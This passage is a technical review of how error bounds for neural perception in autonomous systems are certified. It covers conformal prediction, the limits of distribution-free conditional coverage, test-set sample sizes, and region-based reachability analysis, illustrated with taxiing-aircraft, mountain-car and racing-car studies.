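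Chakraborty and colleagues ran into the same problem with a real network when they built an alarm for the taxiing aircraft. The alarm is a second network that takes one camera image and estimates whether the aircraft is about to leave the runway. It learns from images labelled as safe or unsafe. An engineer can label an image unsafe if the taxiing network's error on it exceeds a threshold, or if the image comes from a state inside the backward reachable tube. Only the second criterion takes into account whether the aircraft goes on to leave the runway.

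The two sets of labels, mapped by offset and heading, disagreed in both directions. The aircraft taxied safely from some states with a large prediction error, presumably because the controller could correct for the bad estimates, but left the runway from others where the initial error was small. The disagreement persisted at error thresholds of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 (the paper gives no unit). No threshold could have removed it, because any threshold low enough to flag an unsafe state also flags every safe state with a larger error.

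Chakraborty and colleagues trained the tube-based alarm on 240,000 morning and night images from three runways and tested it on evening images from five. On average, it caught 98.0% of the unsafe images (its recall) and classified 94.3% of all images correctly. They report that an alarm trained on prediction error inherited the faults of its labels, but they omit its scores for brevity. The earlier conference version, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), also omits those scores and reports recall of 90% to 97% for the tube-based alarm. The evidence that prediction error is a worse training signal therefore comes from the maps, and the size of the difference in performance is unknown.

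Disagreement between networks was no better as a warning sign. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five copies of the taxiing network from different starting weights and flagged every image on which their estimates varied widely. This method missed one group of unsafe states, where the copies agreed on wrong estimates, and flagged safe states near the middle of the map, where they disagreed.

Retraining the taxiing network had uneven results too. When Chakraborty and colleagues added images from the unsafe states of one runway to the training data, the volume of the tube fell by 20%. On 125 random runs at a different airport, the average prediction error fell by 10%. On that runway, however, the retrained network was safer than the original in one part of the map and less safe in another. An engineer who looked only at the average error would have missed the new failures.

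### Why no method can promise coverage at every point

Given the side strip, an engineer might want a bound that holds with probability 0.997 at every state, rather than one that holds for 0.997 of errors on average. Such a bound would be wide where the network is unreliable and tight where it is accurate. Conformal prediction already guarantees average coverage without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution, so it seems reasonable to hope for the stronger guarantee without such assumptions too.

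Vovk (2012), in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression*, proved that this is impossible in any useful form. Write C(x) for the set of errors that a method permits at state x, after it has seen a finite number of test errors. Suppose the method promises that

P(the error lies in C(x), given that the state is x) ≥ 1 − α

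for almost every state x, whatever the distribution of states and errors. Then, if states vary continuously, so that no exact state has a positive probability of turning up, the expected size of C(x) is infinite at almost every x.

Almost any state has a neighbourhood so small that the test set almost certainly contains no image from it. A second network could behave like the real one everywhere else but make enormous errors of every size within that neighbourhood. The two networks would almost certainly produce the same test data, so the method has to give nearly the same bound for both. For the guarantee to hold for the second network, the bound at that state must be enormous, so it is also enormous for the real network, even if the real network is excellent there.

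Limiting the network's output makes the expected size of the bound finite, but the engineer would still learn almost nothing from it. If the offset error cannot fall outside a range of 22 m, the expected size has to be at least 0.997 of that range, or about 21.9 m, at almost every state.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, examined a weaker guarantee, in which coverage of at least 1 − α has to hold only over regions that contain at least a share δ of the data. Raising the average coverage to 1 − αδ is enough to achieve this, because if errors exceeded the bound with a probability above α in any such region, they would exceed it overall with a probability above αδ. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better.

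For the region in the worked example, α and δ are both 0.003, so the average coverage would have to be 0.999991. A conformal bound at that level requires more than 111,000 test errors, and with about that many, the bound is the largest error in the set. The 11,000 images that the 2025 verification may have used are too few to give a finite bound.

The requirement is much smaller if the engineer knows in advance which region to worry about. Ranking 333 errors from that region alone is enough for a conformal bound with a coverage of 0.997 there. A verifier can repeat this for a list of regions, as the mountain-car study does in the case after next. However, nobody had thought to list the side strip, and the guarantee within any region is still only an average over that region.

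Chakraborty and colleagues used a guarantee of this kind for their alarm. They set its threshold using only unsafe images, so that a new unsafe image from the same conditions would trigger it with a probability of at least 99.5%. Average recall on the evening test images rose from 98.0% to 99.2%, a little short of the target because none of the images used to set the threshold were from the evening. False alarms also became more common, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. The guarantee treats unsafe images as a single group, so an alarm with high recall overall could still miss every unsafe image from one rare spot on the runway.

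### Local bounds and the smoothness they need

The impossibility proof depends on an error that can jump to any size between two test images. If such jumps are ruled out, a measurement at one state gives information about the error at nearby states. In 2019, Dean and colleagues assumed that both the network and the process that turns a state into an image are smooth, meaning that a small change of state produces only a small change in the estimate. Under that assumption, an engineer who samples the states densely enough can bound the error near the training data, and the controller then has to keep the machine in the sampled region.

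In its simplest form, the bound uses a number L that limits how fast the error can change with the state. If x is a new state and xᵢ is the nearest state with a measured error, then

|error at x| ≤ |error at xᵢ| + L × (distance from x to xᵢ).

The bound holds at every state within reach of the data, including a spot that makes up 0.3% of the runway or much less. It avoids the histogram's weakness of depending on how often each place appears in the test set.

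The bound holds only if L, the assumed limit on how fast the error changes, is large enough. In the direction along the runway alone, Chakraborty and Bansal's grid points are 1.5 m apart, so no state is more than 0.75 m from one. If the offset error changes by at most 2 m for each metre travelled, the engineer adds 1.5 m to each measured error. But a network that switches from following the centreline to following a side strip can change its estimate abruptly as the strip comes into view. If the error there changes by 10 m per metre, the correct allowance is 7.5 m, which is most of the distance from the centreline to the edge of the runway. An engineer who assumed 2 m per metre would have a false bound there.

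Test data cannot determine L either. The steepest change in error between neighbouring images gives only a lower limit, because the error may rise and fall between them. Someone has to assume a value for L or derive one from the network and a model of how images change with position, and no such model exists for a real camera.

A large L requires many more images to keep the allowance small. To reduce the allowance from 7.5 m to 1.5 m, the grid points along the runway would have to be 0.3 m apart instead of 1.5 m. Making the grid five times finer in all three directions raises the number of images from about 1 million to 129 million. At the speed of the 2022 study, that is about 34 days of computing for one runway at one time of day, and a grid of night images would have shown no sign of the side strip.

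## A bound checked on 500 samples: how precisely a test set measures coverage

A small test set can also mislead, even when no part of the runway differs from the rest. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan et al., 2026) reports an empirical coverage of 99.8% for one error bound and checks another on 500 sampled points. Neither result is strong evidence that the true coverage is as high as 0.997, although both look close to it.

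### Two robots and two samples

VISION-SLS is a method for planning a robot's path from camera images so that the robot stays safe under every error within a bound. A large pre-trained network extracts features from each image, and a small network compresses them into a few numbers. For the two wheeled robots, it outputs three numbers, and each should equal a fixed weighted sum of the robot's position and heading. The bound limits the largest error in these three numbers, rather than the errors in position and heading themselves.

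The 500 points belong to a simulated car in a parking lot, which an overhead camera watches. Part of the camera's view is blocked, and the network makes larger errors there, so the bound is a polynomial that varies with the car's position. Leeman and colleagues fitted it to calibration data by keeping it as low as possible and charging a penalty for each error above it. This method doesn't fix the coverage in advance. They measured it afterwards at 500 randomly sampled states:

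| Calibration points | Empirical coverage | Exceedances among 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.4% | 43 |
| 100 | 92.2% | 39 |
| 250 | 97.4% | 13 |
| 500 | 99% | 5 |
| 1,500 | 99% | 5 |

The 99.8% coverage was measured on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that drove through an office using its own camera. The bound was a constant 0.05, and the coverage is reported "along the trajectory" without a sample size. The robot made three runs of 60 control steps each. One exceedance in those 180 steps would give a coverage of 99.4%, so 99.8% must come from a larger count. That count might include extra camera frames, or it might treat the three numbers at each step separately, since 539 out of 540 is also 99.8%.

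In the parking lot, the planner's guarantee holds as long as the errors stay inside the bound. Leeman and colleagues simulated 750 runs, and the car violated a constraint in 12 of them (1.6%). Errors outside the bound could have caused these violations, but so could the approximation error in the car's equations of motion, which the implementation leaves out.

### What one exceedance in 500 supports

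Suppose a bound had one exceedance among 500 independent test points, an empirical coverage of 99.8%. (This is an illustration, as neither robot's results include such a count.) If the engineer fixed the bound before looking at these points, each one has the same probability q of being an exceedance, where q is 1 minus the true coverage. The number of exceedances then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing at most one is

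(1 − q)^500 + 500 q (1 − q)^499.

With a true coverage of 0.997, this probability is 56%, so the result would be unremarkable. The probability is 29% at 0.995 and only 4% at 0.99, which makes a coverage as low as 0.99 hard to believe. It is 5% at a coverage of 0.9905, which is the lower limit at 95% confidence. A limit calculated this way will be above the true coverage in at most 5% of test sets.

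One exceedance in 500 samples therefore supports a true coverage of at least about 0.99. Even with no exceedances, the lower limit would be only 0.994, so 500 samples cannot establish a coverage of 0.997 at this confidence. For the parking-lot bound, which had five exceedances, the lower limit is about 0.979.

The calculation fails if the engineer chose the bound by looking at the same 500 errors. In the first section's example, the limit of 0.6 m was the 997th smallest of 1,000 errors, so three errors were certain to exceed it whatever the network was like. Because the engineer fixed that count in advance, it gives no information about the true coverage. That information has to come from where the 997th error fell, which requires a different calculation.

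### The largest of 998 errors

The simplest such calculation is the Wilks tolerance limit, which uses the largest absolute error in the test set as the bound. Let Q be the size that 99.7% of all future errors will not exceed. The bound's true coverage is below 0.997 only if the bound is smaller than Q, which means every test error is smaller than Q. For n independent errors, the probability of this is 0.997^n.

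This probability first falls below 5% at n = 998. An engineer with 998 independent errors can therefore use the largest one as a bound and claim a true coverage of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. Claiming the same coverage with 99% confidence requires 1,533 errors. The shape of the error distribution doesn't matter, because the argument uses only the order of the errors.

The drawback is that a single outlier can set the bound. Using the second-largest error instead raises the number of images needed to 1,580, and using the third-largest raises it to about 2,100. A box with one limit set by the largest offset error and the other by the largest heading error also needs 1,580 images, because future errors can exceed either limit.

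Ranking samples by a single score avoids the extra penalty for a box. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes such a score from earlier work by some of the same researchers. They divide the deviation in each variable by a scale for that variable, taken from separate data, and use the largest ratio as the sample's score. If the bound on the score is 1.2, the box extends to 1.2 times the scale in every variable. The share of scores within the bound is then the share of samples with all variables inside the box, so the coverage is clearly joint. It is unclear whether the coverage for the taxiing aircraft is also joint.

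### Why conformal prediction needs only 333

Conformal prediction sets its bound by a similar ranking but makes a weaker promise. For n test errors and a target coverage c, the bound is the error with rank

⌈(n + 1) c⌉,

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 332 errors and a target of 0.997, the rule asks for the 333rd, which doesn't exist. With 333 errors it gives the 333rd, so 333 is the smallest test set that yields a finite bound.

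The rule works because the new error, when ranked with the n test errors, is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. This holds if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Geng and colleagues explain that this uniform rank produces the guarantee. With 333 test errors, the new error has a 1 in 334 chance of being the largest, and otherwise it falls inside the bound. The probability of coverage is therefore 333/334, or just over 0.997.

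Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next.

Conformal prediction needs only a third of the images that Wilks's limit needs, although both use the largest error, because its guarantee is an average over possible test sets. If 1,000 engineers each collect 333 test images, set a bound, and then take one new image, about 997 of the new errors will fall inside their engineer's bound. Some engineers will have drawn an unusually bad image and set a very wide bound, while others will have drawn only easy images and set a bound that is too tight. For 37% of the engineers, the true coverage is below 0.997, and for one in twenty it is below 0.991.

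An engineer who has one test set and will use one bound for years is usually more interested in the true coverage of that bound. Hashemi and colleagues show that if the bound is the error of rank r among n independent errors from a continuous distribution, its true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r. This is the distribution of the r-th smallest of n independent random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the true coverages of the ranked errors behave like those sorted numbers. The average coverage is r/(n + 1), which matches the conformal guarantee. If r equals n, the probability that the true coverage is below c is c^n, which is Wilks's formula.

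For the 1,000 toy errors, the choice of rank makes a large difference:

| Rank of the error used as the bound | Average true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 0.997 | Coverage claimed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 997 (empirical coverage 0.997) | 0.9960 | 65% | 0.9923 |
| 998 (conformal rule) | 0.9970 | 42% | 0.9937 |
| 999 | 0.9980 | 20% | 0.9953 |
| 1,000 (largest error) | 0.9990 | 5% | 0.9970 |

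A bound set directly at the 997th error is more likely than not to have a true coverage below 0.997. All four bounds come from the same 1,000 images, and an engineer could correctly label three of them 0.997, as long as it is clear what the number means.

A figure of 0.997 may even refer to something other than coverage. Hashemi and colleagues studied networks that label every pixel of an image, and for most of these networks they report a guarantee with a coverage of 0.999 and a confidence of 0.997. The confidence follows from using the second largest of 8,000 scores.

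### The gap between 0.9968 and 0.997

The taxiing aircraft's safe and unsafe verdicts are only 0.0002 apart in coverage. Since Lin and colleagues do not state the size of their test set, take 10,000 independent images as a round number. For a fixed box with a true coverage c, the empirical coverage on n images typically differs from c by the standard error,

√(c (1 − c) / n).

At a coverage of c = 0.997 and n = 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.00055, or 5.5 images. The gap between the verdicts is two images. Reducing the standard error to 0.0002 would take about 75,000 test images.

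The two verdicts don't depend on this. The larger box contains the smaller one, so its true coverage is at least as high, and the aircraft is safe under the smaller box and unsafe under the larger one whatever their coverages are. The test set leaves the coverage of each box uncertain. Suppose a single score ranks the errors and the safe box ends at the 9,968th of 10,000. If the engineer collected a second set of 10,000 images under the same conditions, there would be a 40% chance that the safe box contained 9,970 or more of the new errors, in which case the aircraft would have passed at 0.997.

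To claim a true coverage of 0.997 with 95% confidence, an engineer has to extend the box to the 9,980th smallest error, an empirical coverage of 0.998. This box is larger than the one at an empirical coverage of 0.997, under which the original controller already fails. If the box ends at the 9,968th smallest error, the engineer can claim a true coverage of 0.9957 with the same confidence, provided that they chose this rank in advance.

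This problem is quick to fix in a simulator. Rendering and processing 75,000 images would take about half an hour at the speed Chakraborty and Bansal achieved for their million runway images.

### Video frames count for less

So far, we have treated every image as an independent test. But large errors tend to occur together in images from the same drive or flight, so these images measure coverage less precisely than the same number of independent images would.

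*Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. It describes a network that finds the corners and lines of a runway in images from real landing approaches. The 683 test images come from only 38 approaches at 10 airports, or about 18 images per approach. The researchers kept the test airports out of the training data so that the network could not benefit from having seen the same runway before.

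A common correction divides the number of images by

1 + (m − 1) ρ,

where m is the number of images per approach and ρ is the correlation between exceedances within one approach. The result is the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would measure the coverage equally well. If ρ is 0, all 683 images count in full. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 250, and if ρ is 1, so that the errors of an approach are all inside the bound or all outside it, they are worth 38.

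If a bound contained every error in this test set, 683 independent images would support a coverage of 0.9956 at 95% confidence. With 250 independent images, the supported coverage would be 0.988, and with 38 it would be 0.924. It could be lower still if approaches to the same airport tend to fail together. Extracting more frames from the same 38 videos would hardly help. In the worst case, the 998 errors needed for Wilks's limit have to come from 998 separate approaches.

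The same problem affects the TurtleBot's 99.8%. The robot receives five commands per second and drives at no more than 0.4 m/s, so it moves at most 8 cm between commands, and the camera's view barely changes. Nobody can compute a confidence limit from the 99.8% without knowing how the errors cluster. The 500 parking-lot states don't have this problem because Leeman and colleagues sampled them at random.

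Dependence also undermines the conformal guarantee. Successive frames are not exchangeable, since the frame after the last test image resembles that image more than it resembles the first. An engineer can restore exchangeability by shuffling all the frames and setting some aside as new ones, but the guarantee then applies only to other frames from the same videos, not to the next flight. It is sounder to give each whole run a single score, as the mountain-car study does.

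### Choosing the level after seeing the results

The formulas for a ranked bound also assume that the engineer chose the rank before seeing the errors. Lin and colleagues instead computed the verdict at a series of coverages and reported the highest coverage that passed. Their rank therefore depends on the test errors, so a confidence limit for a rank chosen in advance does not automatically apply.

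A limit that holds for all levels at once solves this. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, named after three statisticians, provides one for errors ranked by a single score. For n independent errors, consider the largest gap between empirical and true coverage over every possible bound. The probability that this gap is larger than ε is at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting this to 5% with n = 10,000 gives an ε of about 0.014. The engineer may then scan any number of levels, but an empirical coverage of 0.9968 supports only the claim that true coverage is at least about 0.983. Reducing ε to 0.0002 would take 46 million images.

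The inequality is this loose because it uses the same margin across the whole distribution. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.005 at a coverage of 0.5, nine times as large as at 0.997. The margin has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, so it is wider than an engineer needs for the tail alone.

Checking the box on fresh images gives a tighter bound. The engineer can use 5,000 images to find the largest box that verifies and another 5,000 to check it. The binomial calculation applies because the box is fixed before the second set is used. If 16 of the 5,000 errors in the second set fall outside the box, the true coverage is at least 0.995 with 95% confidence, well above the 0.983 obtained from the same total number of images.

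For the taxiing aircraft, splitting the data may not be necessary. Under the linear approximation used earlier, a box is safe if its offset limit plus 33.8 times its heading limit is below about 10 m. That threshold depends on the controller and the runway width, not on the test errors, so an engineer could count the images whose combined error exceeds it and apply the binomial calculation directly, however many levels they had scanned. This doesn't quite apply to the boxes of Lin and colleagues, whose proportions come from the test errors.

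Reusing a test set to choose between networks is harder to justify, because it can inflate the reported coverage. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that all have a true coverage of 0.997 for a given box, and tests each on the same 10,000 images. Each network would have 30 exceedances on average. If the exceedances were independent across networks, the best network would have only about 20, and the team would report a coverage of 0.998 for a network that is no better than the others. In practice, the networks probably fail on many of the same images, which makes the effect smaller.

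The team can allow for this if it decides in advance how many candidates to test. For 20 candidates, dividing the 5% risk of a false claim by 20 leaves 0.25% for each network. Under Wilks's limit, that only about doubles the number of images needed, from 998 to 1,995. The correction doesn't work if the team keeps adjusting the network in response to its test errors until one version passes, because the number of attempts is then open-ended.

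### 200,000 samples

When samples are very easy to generate, these difficulties mostly disappear. Hashemi and colleagues describe an example from the earlier work, in which the researchers bounded the two outputs of a network with 60 hidden layers. The inputs were 784 random numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The researchers ranked 200,000 samples by score and used the score at rank 199,998 to set the box, which left two samples outside it. They aimed for an exceedance rate of at most 0.0001, or a coverage of at least 0.9999.

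If the true exceedance rate were 0.0001, about 20 of the 200,000 samples should lie beyond the bound. The Beta formula gives a probability of about 1 in 2 million that the bound misses its target. This is far more cautious than 95% confidence requires, since using the largest of about 30,000 errors as the bound would have been enough.

Hashemi and colleagues then ran a million new samples through the network, and the share that fell outside the box was 0.000013. The formula predicts 0.000015 on average. This is good evidence that the method's guarantee holds when the samples are independent and come from the same source as the new ones. A random-number generator meets both conditions by design.

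Photographs from real flights are much harder to get. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* uses 8,125 images across its training, validation and test sets. Even if all of them were independent, none had been used for training and a bound contained every error, they would show only that coverage is at least 0.9996, at 95% confidence.

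## A mountain car and a racing car: from single images to whole runs

A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 600 in a 20-second run. If an error bound has a true coverage of 0.997 per image, the error exceeds the bound on an average of 600 × 0.003, or 1.8, images per run, however the errors depend on one another. The share of runs with no exceedance can be anywhere from zero to 99.7%, depending on how the exceedances are distributed. It is zero if every run contains one or two exceedances, about 16% (0.997^600) if exceedances are independent, about 94% if they come in streaks that last a second on average, and 99.7% if the network fails on every image of a few runs and on no others.

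A worst-case proof needs the per-run coverage. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of several events occurs to the sum of their probabilities. Here that sum is 1.8, so the bound does not help to find the per-run coverage, because no probability exceeds 1.

Measuring per-run coverage directly is better. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), Waite, Geng and colleagues did this for a simulated car in a valley by treating each run as one data point. The same team (Geng and colleagues) later extended the method and added a small racing car.

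### One score per run

The simplest version of the method scores each run by its largest absolute error. A bound contains every error in a run exactly when it is at least as large as the run's score, so the share of scores within the bound is the share of runs in which no error exceeds it. The conformal rank rule then applies to runs instead of images. Errors within a run may persist or follow any other pattern, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

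Per-run scores also reveal regions with large errors that an average over images hides. In the runway example, a bound with a coverage of 0.997 could exclude the errors on every image from a region that has 0.3% of the test images. If one run in ten crosses that region, a tenth of the per-run scores will be large, and a bound with a per-run coverage of 0.997 has to contain nearly all of those large scores.

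A per-run bound is much wider than a per-image bound at the same level. At a level of 0.997, the rank rule requires at least 333 runs. With 333 runs of 600 images each, the per-run bound is the largest error among all 199,800 images, whereas a per-image bound would leave about 600 of those errors outside. The taxiing aircraft's original controller failed at a per-image coverage of 0.997, so it would probably also fail against a per-run bound at that level.

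### Limits that change over time

If errors are large only at certain moments, a single limit is needlessly wide the rest of the time. One alternative is to calibrate each time step separately, by ranking the errors from all calibration runs at step 1, then those at step 2, and so on. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans paths for a robot that balances on a ball, uses this method for the predicted positions of moving obstacles and notes that the guarantee holds only for each step individually. To cover a whole horizon of N steps, the engineer has to divide the permitted probability of a miss by N, which makes every limit wider.

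A per-run level of 0.997 permits a miss probability of 0.003, which leaves 0.000005 for each step when divided equally among 600 steps. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum number of calibration runs as (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a miss. A δ of 0.000005 requires about 200,000 runs, or 46 days of driving, whereas a δ of 0.003 requires 333 runs, which take less than two hours.

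Dividing the probability in this way makes the limits barely wider than necessary if misses at different steps are independent. When errors persist, misses fall in the same runs, and the limits become needlessly wide. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, measured this effect on a network that predicts where a simulated pedestrian will walk over the next 20 steps. They aimed for 95% coverage over the whole path, but the separate limits were far wider than that target required and contained 99.45% of paths on average.

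Cleaveland and colleagues proposed a weighted score instead. If e₁ to e_T are the absolute errors at steps 1 to T, the score of a run is

max(w₁e₁, w₂e₂, …, w_T e_T),

where the weights w₁ to w_T add up to 1. The conformal rule gives a single bound C on this score, and the limit at step t is C/w_t. Steps with large errors get small weights and therefore wide limits. An optimization program picks the weights that make C as small as possible, using a separate set of runs so that the final ranking remains valid. With this score, coverage of the pedestrian paths fell to 95.58%, close to the target, and the limits shrank. The method is still in use: *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) adopts it and describes the union bound over time steps as naive.

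Limits that depend on time suit predictions, which usually get worse further into the future. A camera's errors often depend more on where the machine is than on time. If one aircraft reaches a misleading strip at step 40 and another at step 60, a time-based limit has to be wide at both steps, even for aircraft nowhere near the strip.

### Limits that change with the state

Waite and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions and set a separate error limit for each. A run's score in a region is the largest error it makes while its state is there. A run that visits the region twice still gets one score, and a run that never enters it cannot exceed the limit. If the permitted probability of a miss in region i is αᵢ, the rank rule gives a limit that a new run stays within throughout that region with probability at least 1 − αᵢ.

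By the union bound, the probability that a run breaks a limit anywhere is at most α₁ + α₂ + … + α_M, where M is the number of regions. The engineer therefore chooses the α values to add up to the total probability permitted for the run.

If seven regions share a total of 0.05 equally, each gets 1/140. With 1,500 calibration runs that all pass through every region, each limit is the 1,491st smallest score, with nine scores above it. Dividing the same 0.05 among 90 time steps would require at least 1,799 runs. Using regions requires far fewer because the union bound adds up seven terms instead of 90.

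### The reachability theorem

Let H(x) be the error limit at state x. Starting from a set of initial states, reachability analysis computes sets X₁, X₂, …, X_T. Each contains every state the machine can be in at that step, provided that no error has exceeded H. Geng and colleagues prove that if a run respects H throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α, then

P(the state lies in X_k at every step k) ≥ 1 − α.

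If every error up to step k stays within its limit, X_k contains the state at step k. A run whose state is outside X_k must therefore have had at least one error that exceeded its limit. The probability that a run contains such an error is at most α, so the probability that its state ever leaves the sets is also at most α.

With a per-run coverage of 95%, the machine therefore stays inside the computed sets with a probability of at least 95%. If none of these sets contains a failure state and the equations of motion are right, the machine is safe for the whole run with at least that probability.

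The conformal guarantee for H again holds on average over calibration sets. When a single limit is computed from 1,500 runs at the 95% level, its true coverage typically differs from 95% by about half a percentage point.

### Choosing regions and sharing out the misses

The best regions keep the reachable sets small, but computing these sets takes hours or days, which is too long to repeat for thousands of candidate divisions. Geng and colleagues instead use a quick substitute that adds up the error limits at all the states in a set of recorded runs, giving more weight to regions that the runs visit often and to early time steps. Early errors matter more because a set that is too large at one step makes all the later sets larger. In the mountain-car study, the weight falls by 10% at each step, so a limit at step 44 counts about 1% as much as one at the start.

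The regions are restricted to boxes, formed by cutting the state space at chosen values of each variable. A genetic algorithm searches for good cuts. It starts with 1,000 random divisions. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest with combinations and random variations of the ones it kept.

The first version of the method used the same αᵢ for every region. In the later version, the algorithm chooses these values as well. A slightly higher αᵢ can shrink the limit a lot in a region where a few runs have much larger errors than the rest, but it makes little difference where the scores are nearly equal.

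The search for cuts uses a separate set of runs. If it used the same runs that later set the limits, those limits would probably be too tight for new runs.

### Branching and merging

Regions make the reachability computation harder. When a reachable set crosses the boundary between two regions, the parts on either side have different error limits. The program follows the two parts separately, and each may split again at the next step.

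Waite and colleagues remove any resulting branch that lies inside another, which speeds up the computation without enlarging the final sets. Geng and colleagues also cap the number of branches. When there are too many, their program groups those with nearby midpoints and replaces each group with one set that encloses the whole group. The proof stays valid because no reachable state is lost, but the new set also contains states that the machine cannot reach.

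### The mountain car

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Its position p runs from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity v and thrust u determine how it moves:

next p = p + v

next v = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The thrust lies between −1 and 1, so the engine contributes at most 0.0015 per step, while gravity can contribute 0.0025. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so it has to back up the left-hand slope first to gain momentum.

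A perception network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image of 400 × 600 pixels, and a second network, the controller, sets the thrust. The controller also receives the true velocity, since a single image does not show how fast the car is moving. Waite and colleagues trained the perception network on images with different levels of contrast, then blurred the images in the experiment by overlaying copies shifted slightly to the left and right. With the blur, the network's errors varied sharply with the car's position. The calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the experiment shows how well the method works when the perception network is poor, but not when conditions change after calibration.

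Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps. They used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 as a test. The target coverage was 95% for the whole run. The table compares equal shares of the permitted misses with the best of four time-based versions. The total width is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all 90 steps, and the coverage is the share of test runs that never exceeded a limit.

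| Error limits | Total width | Largest width at one step | Computing time | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the total width was 21% smaller than with time-based limits, but the computation took five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than the time-based ones. Letting the algorithm choose unequal shares reduced the total width by at most 4%, and with seven regions it made no difference.

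Geng and colleagues count the regions' higher test coverage as a further advantage. But with 2,000 test runs, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the gap between 94.2% and 95.2% is weak evidence of a real difference. The coverage of 95.2% does show that the union bound was nearly tight here. Exceedances in different regions must have occurred mostly in different runs, or coverage would have been well above 95%.

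The earlier study shows how much the position of the cuts between regions matters. With a single limit for all positions, the largest reachable set was 0.939 wide, more than half the length of the track. With regions of equal length, the width was 0.230 for four regions, 0.520 for five and 0.203 for seven. With the seven regions chosen by the genetic algorithm, it was 0.115.

The 95% guarantee does not quite apply to these widths. The cars in the calibration runs started between −0.55 and −0.45, but Waite and colleagues computed the sets in their table only for starts between −0.51 and −0.49. (The later study splits its starting range into 200 pieces of 0.0001, which add up to the same width of 0.02.) About a fifth of the runs start in this narrower range. If all the runs with an exceedance started there, a quarter of the runs from that range would have one, and coverage there would be only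 75%. There is no sign that this happened, but the theorem does not rule it out. Waite and colleagues also plotted the sets for the full starting range, where the theorem applies directly, and the region-based sets were smaller than the time-based ones at every step.

### The racing car

The second machine is a simulated racing car, a tenth of full size, that has to take a corner between two corridors. Its lidar measures distances to the walls with laser beams. A network uses 21 distances to estimate how far the car's heading and position differ from a planned path. A particle filter then smooths these estimates by keeping 2,000 guesses about the car's state and giving more weight to those that fit the measurements.

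The controller adds the heading and position estimates and steers 15 degrees left or right, depending on the sign of the sum. Geng and colleagues therefore bound the error in the sum itself, which avoids the question of joint coverage that arose for the taxiing aircraft.

Most of the large errors occurred near the corner, so the algorithm divided the floor plan into regions in both directions. The data again came from 4,000 runs, each with 50 steps at ten steps per second. This time, 1,000 runs were for choosing the regions, 1,000 for setting the limits and 2,000 for testing them. The target was again 95%.

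With nine regions and unequal shares, the reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 m² and came no closer than 20.95 cm to a wall. The time-based limits with the smallest area gave 2.469 m² and 19.82 cm. For the racing car, then, the area was only 0.5% smaller and the distance from the wall about a centimetre greater, though the paper describes the reduction in set size as significant in both experiments. Both methods show that the car has at least a 95% probability of taking the corner without hitting a wall, provided that it does not skid.

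The more notable difference is in test coverage, which was 97.5% with the nine regions and 94.6% with the time-based limits. The region-based limits contained all the errors in more runs without making the reachable sets any larger. Coverage above the target also means that the limits could have been tighter. Errors in different regions probably often exceeded their limits in the same run, which makes the union bound overly conservative.

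Here most of the branching came from the controller. Whenever the estimated sum could be either positive or negative, the program had to follow both a full left turn and a full right turn. The cap on the number of branches made a large difference:

| Maximum number of branches | Total area | Distance from the wall | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
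| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 hours |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

Raising the cap above 100 branches took more computing time but did not increase the distance from the wall. The car is closest to the wall just after the corner, a little more than halfway through the run. With a high enough cap, the program merges branches only after that point, so the merging enlarges only the later sets. An engineer who only wants to know whether the car hits the wall could set the cap at 100 branches and use a third of the time that 500 would take.

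### The number of runs needed for 0.997

Both experiments used a level of 95%, at which one run in 20 may contain an exceedance. At 0.997, the minimum number of calibration runs depends on how many limits share the permitted 0.003:

| Error limits | Permitted probability of a miss for each | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole run | 0.003 | 333 |
| One for each of 7 regions | 0.00043 | 2,333 |
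| One for each of 9 regions | 0.00033 | 2,999 |
| One for each of 600 time steps | 0.000005 | 199,999 |

The 1,500 runs used to set the mountain car's limits would allow at most four equal shares at this level. A single weighted score over all the regions would bring the minimum back to 333 runs, plus those needed to choose the weights. Geng and colleagues suggest adapting the method of Cleaveland and colleagues to regions in this way, but have not yet done so.

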